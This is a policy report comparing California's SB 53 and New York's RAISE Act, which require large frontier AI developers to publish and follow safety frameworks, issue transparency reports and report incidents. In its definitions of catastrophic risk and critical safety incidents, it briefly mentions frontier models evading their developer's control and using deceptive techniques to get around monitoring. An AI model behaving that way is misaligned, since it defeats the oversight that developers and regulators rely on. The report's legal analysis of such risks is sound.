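# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: making AI companies' safety frameworks a legal duty

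## Company safety frameworks before the laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the legislature rewrote it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Companies had been writing these frameworks voluntarily for two years before either law was signed, so any judgement of the laws has to start with them.

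Both the companies' safety frameworks and the two state laws concern frontier models. A foundation model is a large AI system that a company trains on very broad data and adapts to many uses, from conversation to programming. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the limit of what anyone has built. The laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, while companies have mostly used looser, relative definitions. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it to ignore its developer's restrictions, so companies worry about theft as well as misuse.

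Amodei (2023), the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* why a developer would want a safety framework. He argued that AI's general improvement is fairly predictable because it follows the growth of computing power, but that it is hard to predict when a specific skill will appear. Some of these skills, such as helping to build a biological weapon, are dangerous. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to be able to go supersonic. His answer was that a company should promise not to release a model in which tests find a certain ability, or train a stronger one, until certain safeguards are in place.

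### What a framework contains

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks. The frameworks differ a good deal, but most have the same basic structure.

The first part is a set of capability thresholds, which are descriptions, written in advance, of things a model might become able to do that would make severe harm much more likely. Companies set these thresholds by working through plausible ways a model could lead to a catastrophe. The most common are that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, that it automates serious cyberattacks, or that it automates AI research and so brings on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. Nine of the twelve frameworks have such thresholds, mostly described in words. xAI uses numbers instead. To be released,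 its models must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. Numerical thresholds are easier to check than verbal ones, but xAI's limit on dishonest answers is not demanding.

A threshold is useful only if companies test whether a model has reached it, and they call these tests evaluations. The main technical worry is that evaluations will underestimate what a model can do. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will look harmless when tested, yet someone who steals its weights can train the refusals away. Seven frameworks therefore commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability, for instance by testing a version that does not refuse, training it further on the task in question, or giving it tools. OpenAI regards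 even thorough results as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. Microsoft runs a first round of tests at least every six months, while the Korean internet company Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

The better-developed frameworks pair particular safeguards with particular thresholds. Some safeguards protect the weights from theft, and others limit what users can get from a released model by training it to refuse, monitoring its output, or vetting the people who get fuller access. Google DeepMind recommends its security level 2 for a model that gives real help towards weapons of mass harm, and level 4 for a model that could replace any of its own AI research teams, though it says the whole field would have to adopt level 4 together. For cases where the safeguards are not ready, nine of the frameworks have terms for withholding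 release and eight have terms for halting development.

All twelve frameworks have some provision for internal governance. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company carries out its policy. At the coding company Magic, a staff member reports to the board every quarter. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk.

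All twelve companies expect to revise their frameworks. Anthropic's board must approve any change after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic commits to publishing the new version, with a log of changes, before it takes effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each plan a review at least once a year. All three companies keep the final decision on revisions to themselves. This affects every other part of a framework, since a company that may rewrite a threshold may do so just before a model reaches it.

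### One threshold, step by step

Four months before California's governor signed SB 53, Anthropic put into effect a version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that includes a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

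Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. It defines this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure of training computation that also gives credit for better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A model that meets either threshold goes through full testing. Other models are not tested further unless the Responsible Scaling Officer chooses to order full testing.

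In Anthropic's full assessment, researchers try to get dangerous help from the model using the resources a realistic attacker would have. Because attackers may break the model's restrictions or steal its weights, the researchers test versions without the usual safety training. Anthropic must then show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available techniques. If it cannot, it must treat the model as having reached it.

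Crossing the threshold triggers Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standards. The deployment standard requires, among other things, several layers of defence against misuse, and adversarial testing to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. The security standard requires strong protection of the model's weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic must also confirm through a further assessment that the model does not need the next safety level.

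If Anthropic cannot meet the standards immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same assurance. If that is not possible, Anthropic commits to replacing the model with a weaker one or, if the unmet standard is for security, deleting the weights. It also commits not to train models of similar or greater ability until it meets the security standard.

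Anthropic's framework goes well beyond a statement of values, and parts of it are quite exact. But its key phrase, "significantly help", has no number attached, and Anthropic's own staff decide when it applies. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The wording of these thresholds also differs between companies, which can change the result. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Amazon measures it against other publicly available research and existing tools, a baseline that rises as those tools improve. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's, even if both companies applied their rules honestly.

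Companies have acted on promises like these. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But the developers ran the procedure and judged its result themselves.

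### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

The idea of company safety frameworks came from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR. Anthropic was the first major company to adopt one, on 19 September 2023. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic described the policy's protocols as ones it was "unilaterally adopting" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

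On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies listed in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Google and Meta, as well as Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

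AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. Each company undertook to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how the company chose them, and state what the company would do if a model met or exceeded one. In the extreme, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised to be open about how they were carrying this out, except where openness would add to the risk or disproportionately expose sensitive commercial information. The text describes the commitments as voluntary. It names no body to judge compliance and sets no penalty for breaking them.

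Most signatories published a document. The March 2025 edition of METR's comparison covered twelve frameworks, three of which had existed the previous August. Ten of the twelve came from the original sixteen companies that signed in Seoul. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had also promised a framework, though some of them may not train models close to the frontier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

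### What held companies to their word

Reputation gave companies some reason to follow their safety frameworks before the laws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their standing affects recruitment or relations with regulators. That research concerns public scrutiny in general, so it does not show how a company behaves when keeping a promise would mean giving up a major release.

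Staff mattered too, perhaps more. Amodei spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months, and saw this as a signal to employees that the leadership took it seriously. He also wanted missed safety deadlines to delay training and products, so that teams would have to plan around them. Employees are best placed to notice a broken commitment. Anthropic gave its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Investors also had a reason to care, since a framework helps them judge a company's exposure to AI risks, but they want products on the market too. Anthropic's policy was a formal directive of the board, which ultimately answered to a trust made up of outsiders.

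Before these laws, no American statute required a company to have a safety framework, to follow the one it had, or to tell anyone when it departed from it. The European Union had gone further. Its AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most powerful models, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework. In the United States, a company could abandon a commitment if it was willing to accept bad press and unhappy staff, and several later loosened theirs. Outsiders often could not have shown that a company had broken its framework, since, as Stelling and colleagues point out, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say.

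### Regulation or ratification

Several of the people behind these documents expected law to follow. Amodei described company policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. At Seoul, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the voluntary commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, thought that the commitments laid a foundation for domestic regulation. California and New York have now passed laws, and people disagree about what those laws did. Some say they ratified industry practice by requiring companies to keep writing a document they were already writing. Others say they are real regulation because they turned promises into duties that a state can enforce. A third group agrees that the laws impose real constraints but objects that they go too far.

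The rest of this report sorts these claims by one test. A law regulates if it changes what a company must do or penalizes it for doing less, and it ratifies if it restates existing practice and leaves the content to the company. The fair baseline for existing practice is the frameworks in METR's March 2025 edition, which appeared six months before SB 53 became law.

By this test, a law also counts as regulation if it makes doing less costly. Suppose a law requires Anthropic to follow its own CBRN-3 commitment and fines it for failing to. Anthropic was already doing what the law requires, so its conduct doesn't change when the law takes effect, but it would now be fined for abandoning the commitment. If Anthropic may rewrite the commitment whenever it likes and follow the new version instead, the law does much less to discourage it from doing less. A law can also ratify what some companies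 already do while regulating others. A bare duty to publish a framework would ratify what Anthropic and OpenAI were doing in 2025, but would require something new of a frontier company that had never written one.

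## What the California and New York laws require

The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry best practice. It passed a law anyway because it found that some developers' reporting was not consistent or complete enough to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding.

Most of SB 53 is in California's Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10, and a separate chapter of the Labor Code protects employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature passed the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on the agreement that the legislature will then change it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to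 Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the first version and replaced it with a new Article 44-B of the General Business Law, so the June 2025 bill is not a guide to companies' current duties. Much of the new article copies SB 53 word for word.

### Who the laws cover

Both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification by the developer. Otherwise, a company could stop its main run just short of the limit and call the rest of the training something else.

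A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A company that starts a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day.

Most businesses that use AI fall outside this definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that a company isn't a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or licenses other people's models or builds applications on them. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that retrains someone else's frontier model. The definition refers to the computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a hospital adapting a large model with a little extra training isn't covered. But the rule for counting computing power adds the original training run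 to later modifications, and it doesn't specify who must have carried out the original run. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify models to examine their position more closely.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Revenue unrelated to AI counts, so a small frontier developer owned by a big retailer would qualify. Because the test is revenue, a start-up that had raised billions from investors and spent them on training but sold little would not.

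New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. SB 53 has no such geographic limit. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

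### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which both laws define in the same words. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The danger must be that, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, the developer will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

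- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. If a model helped ten thousand separate fraudsters steal $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The second item also excludes a cyberattack that a criminal closely directs using the model as a tool, however much damage it does, because a human is supervising the conduct. The weapons item has no human oversight condition, and it covers a model that only assists a person.

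Both laws also exclude three sources of risk: information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as a loss of property. An attack that destroyed $100 million of a bank's equipment and took $5 billion off its market value would therefore fall short of the limit.

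Neither legislature defined "expert-level assistance", so a developer has to decide how much help that is, much as Anthropic's staff decide when a model can "significantly help" someone make a weapon.

### The statutory framework

A large frontier developer must write a statutory framework, implement it, comply with it, and publish it where people can easily find it on its website. The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and describe how the developer deals with ten topics:

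1. building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has those abilities;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
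5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance to make sure that all this happens;
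10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The two laws require frameworks to cover the same topics but word the requirement differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks as identical. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague paragraph might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's, though New York's does not define how much detail is enough.

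Under both laws, the developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and does not need the state's approval for them. Developers must describe how they approach outside assessment, but this may not require them to have one done.

The duty to comply has more force, because it covers whatever the company has written in its framework. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons before release, and the developer releases one without testing it. This would have been an embarrassment in 2025, but SB 53 makes it a violation for which the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty.

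A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no changes. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it has 30 days after the change to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't need permission, and neither law requires the new version to be as strict as the old one. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter about timing, since the company promised to publish a new version before it took effect.

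### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must be out before the deployment or at the same time. The basic report has seven items:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
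- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A smaller frontier developer could fill this in within an hour. It requires nothing about danger.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. Many developers already publish a long document called a system card or model card when they release a model, and both laws accept one that contains the required information. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures.

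Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software. Giving it to a third party mainly to help develop or evaluate it does not count. A company can therefore use a finished frontier model for its own research for a year without having to publish a transparency report.

### Risk from internal use

A large frontier developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. In California the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In New York they go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws exempt the summaries from public records requests.

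By default, the summaries are due every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, but in New York DIGIT has to agree to the change. The National Law Review reports that current New York guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for the first three months of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

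Both laws require a summary of "any assessment", but neither specifies how thorough an assessment must be. The pressure to do a serious one comes from the framework, because the developer must explain there how it assesses internal use and then do what it described.

### False statements and redactions

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is implementing or complying with its framework. Neither ban is limited to official filings, so as worded, both would cover a blog post or an interview.

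The law makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive says that the company's newest model has passed all its safety tests. If an engineer had sent her a report that wrongly showed every test as complete, the exception should apply, because she was honest and had good reason to believe it. If she had never asked whether the tests were done, she might still have been sincere, but the statement would be hard to call reasonable.

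Developers may redact the documents they publish under these laws only when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years.

### Incident reports

All frontier developers, including the smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents to the state. Both laws limit the term to four kinds of event:

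- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authority, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

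Only the last can happen without anyone being harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident.

In California, a developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, it must report to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has, so it cannot delay the deadline by keeping its investigation open. SB 53 does not define "discovering". A developer could try to argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended, and California's text does less than New York's to rule out that argument.

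If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both laws require it to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. In New York, this notice does not replace the ordinary 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the state's own page.

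A developer's incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. The state offices must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Incident reports, like the internal-use summaries, are exempt from public records requests, and each office will publish an annual report that combines the information and removes names.

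Both laws let a developer follow a federal rule on reporting these incidents in place of the state one if the state agency (Cal OES in California, DIGIT in New York) has designated that rule. The agency may designate a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law. In New York, it must also send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when filing it.

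### Penalties and who may sue

The attorney general of each state can ask a court for a civil penalty against a large frontier developer that

- fails to publish or send a required document, or publishes or sends one that does not meet the law's requirements;
- makes a false or misleading statement of the kind the law bans;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

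California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $600 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.17% of that revenue and $3 million is 0.5%. Neither law explains how to count violations. If a developer skips a required test on five models, the attorney general might claim one violation or five, which would change the maximum penalty.

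Both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

Ordinary people can't sue under these provisions. In California only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and New York's law excludes a private right of action. Someone injured by a model could still bring any claim that existing law allows, because both laws leave other legal duties and remedies in place. In New York a large frontier developer may argue in its defence that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

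### California's protection for employees

SB 53 does give one group of private people their own legal claim. Its Labor Code chapter protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting certain concerns, or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

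An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that their report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case goes on, and can make it pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

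Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about these rights. A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. New York's Article 44-B has no equivalent chapter.

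### What New York adds

New York's main addition is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three contacts who will answer the state's questions. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 per cent or more.

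The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so the public can see which ones consider themselves covered. California has no such official list.

The text gives DIGIT no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, although the prohibition resembles a licensing requirement. A developer meets the requirement by filing the right information and paying its share of the scheme's costs. If it fails to file or files false information, DIGIT can, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. A developer that fails to pay its share also owes that amount. The Department of Financial Services must divide the whole cost of running the scheme among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the law does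 not state the basis for the shares.

New York also gives DIGIT a general power to adopt any regulations it needs to implement the law. DIGIT may consider requiring more reporting or publication where that would help safety and transparency. The law suggests requiring information about what happened after an incident, plans for sharing information, and frameworks sent directly to the office. DIGIT can therefore add reporting duties without a new law, but this power is about information and doesn't clearly extend to setting safety standards for models. California gave Cal OES only a narrow power to designate equivalent federal rules for incident reporting. The state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

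| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, with affiliates | Same |
| Link to the state | No clause | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Statutory framework | Ten topics; how the developer "approaches" them | Same ten topics; "in detail" how it "handles" them |
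| Changes to the framework | Annual review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | Same |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Same |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule DIGIT agrees to |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery, to Cal OES | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief, to DIGIT |
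| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
| Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years; share of DIGIT's costs |
| Penalties (large developers only) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
| Who can enforce | Attorney general; covered employees for retaliation | Attorney general; DIGIT for disclosure failures |
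| Rulemaking | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules | General power, including new reporting duties |
| Employee protection | Yes | None in the act |

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a foundation model with 8×10^25 operations. This is below the 10^26 limit, so the company can release the model without any obligations under either law. It later fine-tunes the model with another 3×10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.1×10^26, so the fine-tuned version is a frontier model. The company becomes a frontier developer before the total passes the limit. If it planned the fine-tuning from the start, its status changes when the original training run begins. If it decided later, its status changes when it begins the fine-tuning that it intends to exceed the limit. The original version stays outside both laws even if the company keeps selling it.

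Say the company releases the new version in both states on 1 March 2027, and that its revenue with affiliates was $600 million in 2026. It is a large frontier developer, and California requires it to:

- publish a statutory framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change on 1 June, it must publish the new version and its reasons by 1 July;
- publish a transparency report by 1 March, with the risk summaries;
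- send Cal OES summaries of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule;
- report any critical safety incident within 15 days. If it discovers one on 10 May, the report is due by 25 May. If lives are in immediate danger, it must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours;
- make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework;
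- protect and inform covered employees, and run the anonymous channel.

New York requires the company to do all of this except the last item. The framework must describe the company's practices in detail, and the incident report is due much sooner. If staff learned enough at 9 a.m. on 10 May to reasonably believe that an incident had happened, the company has until 9 a.m. on 13 May to report it. The company must also file a disclosure statement and pay its share of DIGIT's costs. If any of the fine-tuning takes place in New York after the law takes effect, the company must file the statement before that work begins, well ahead of the release.

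With $100 million in revenue, the same company with the same model owes much less. California requires it to:

- publish the basic transparency report by 1 March;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and imminent danger within 24 hours;
- make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages it;
- tell covered employees their rights and not retaliate against them.

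In New York the company has the first three duties, but it must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Neither state requires it to have a framework, internal-use summaries or an anonymous reporting channel, and it doesn't have to register in New York. If it failed to publish or report as required, neither state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty under these laws. A covered employee in California could still sue it for retaliation.

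The model is equally capable in both cases, so the difference in duties comes entirely from revenue. The smaller company would also have counted as large if a group with $450 million in revenue of its own had controlled it, because their combined revenue would have been $550 million. If it stays independent and its sales reach $600 million in 2027, it becomes large on 1 January 2028, and neither law gives it a grace period for writing a framework.

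### What is in force and what starts in 2027

Throughout 2026, only California's duties bind developers. SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports, false statements and employee protection all took effect on 1 January 2026, along with its penalties. The duties that begin on 1 January 2027 fall mostly on the state. From that date, Cal OES must report annually on incidents, and the attorney general must report annually on what covered employees have disclosed. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by the same day.

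The duties, penalties and rulemaking power in New York's law take effect on 1 January 2027, and DIGIT's annual reports start a year later. Infobae reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January, but a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts at the beginning of 2027 and also requires independent audits.

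New York may soon change its law again. Legislators have proposed a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, and PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes its main terms. The maximum penalties would apply for each day of a violation, so a repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million. Developers would need an outside safety audit every year, and a senior officer would have to certify their filings. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including companies with low revenue.

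## The view that the laws ratify industry practice

Many people, including supporters, have described SB 53 and the RAISE Act as ratifying industry practice, though few have used that word. While SB 53 awaited the governor's signature, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it "codifies these voluntary commitments" and so creates a level playing field (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*). Anthropic also supported the bill and, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, said it would simply formalize what Anthropic and other AI companies already did. Opponents of the laws see codifying existing practice as protection for incumbents.

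Journalists reached a similar conclusion, often with less enthusiasm. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the required documents as ones "that most already share publicly, albeit inconsistently". Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* called the bill "more like a formalization of existing industry practices than a regulatory hammer". Ars Technica and KQED made much the same complaint as each other in their headlines, *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* and *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Most of this commentary concerns California, but Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) covers both laws and finds that they "don't feature radically new ideas".

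Wiener's word, "codifies", is more generous than "ratifies", because codifying a promise may give the state the power to enforce it. Critics complain that California and New York mostly gave official approval to what companies were already doing.

### A weak framework is lawful

The best evidence for this view is the text of the laws. A large frontier developer must cover ten topics in its framework, but neither law sets a minimum standard for any of them. A developer could set only one biological threshold, a model that could take a complete novice from nothing to a finished weapon without any other help. Its framework could say that two employees test for this once a year and that, if a model reaches the threshold, the chief executive will "consider appropriate measures". If the framework also had an honest paragraph on each of the other topics, and the company did what it wrote, it would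 appear to comply with SB 53. New York would require it to describe the same weak practices in more detail.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and argues that SB 53 would let a company write, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". This is probably an overstatement, because both laws define a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and an attorney general could argue that a document saying the company does almost nothing isn't a framework. The protocols of the imaginary developer above would be much harder to challenge.

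The group also points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market. The company's own framework might require it to act, but the company can rewrite that commitment.

The duty to comply could even weaken frameworks. A state can penalize a company for breaking a promise but not for not making it, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less.

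Even where the laws refer to standards outside the company, they rely on the industry. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which the large developers largely set themselves. A system card of the kind they already publish can serve as the transparency report. The California legislature acknowledges, in the findings that open the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, imposes a general duty of care.

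### Legal endogeneity

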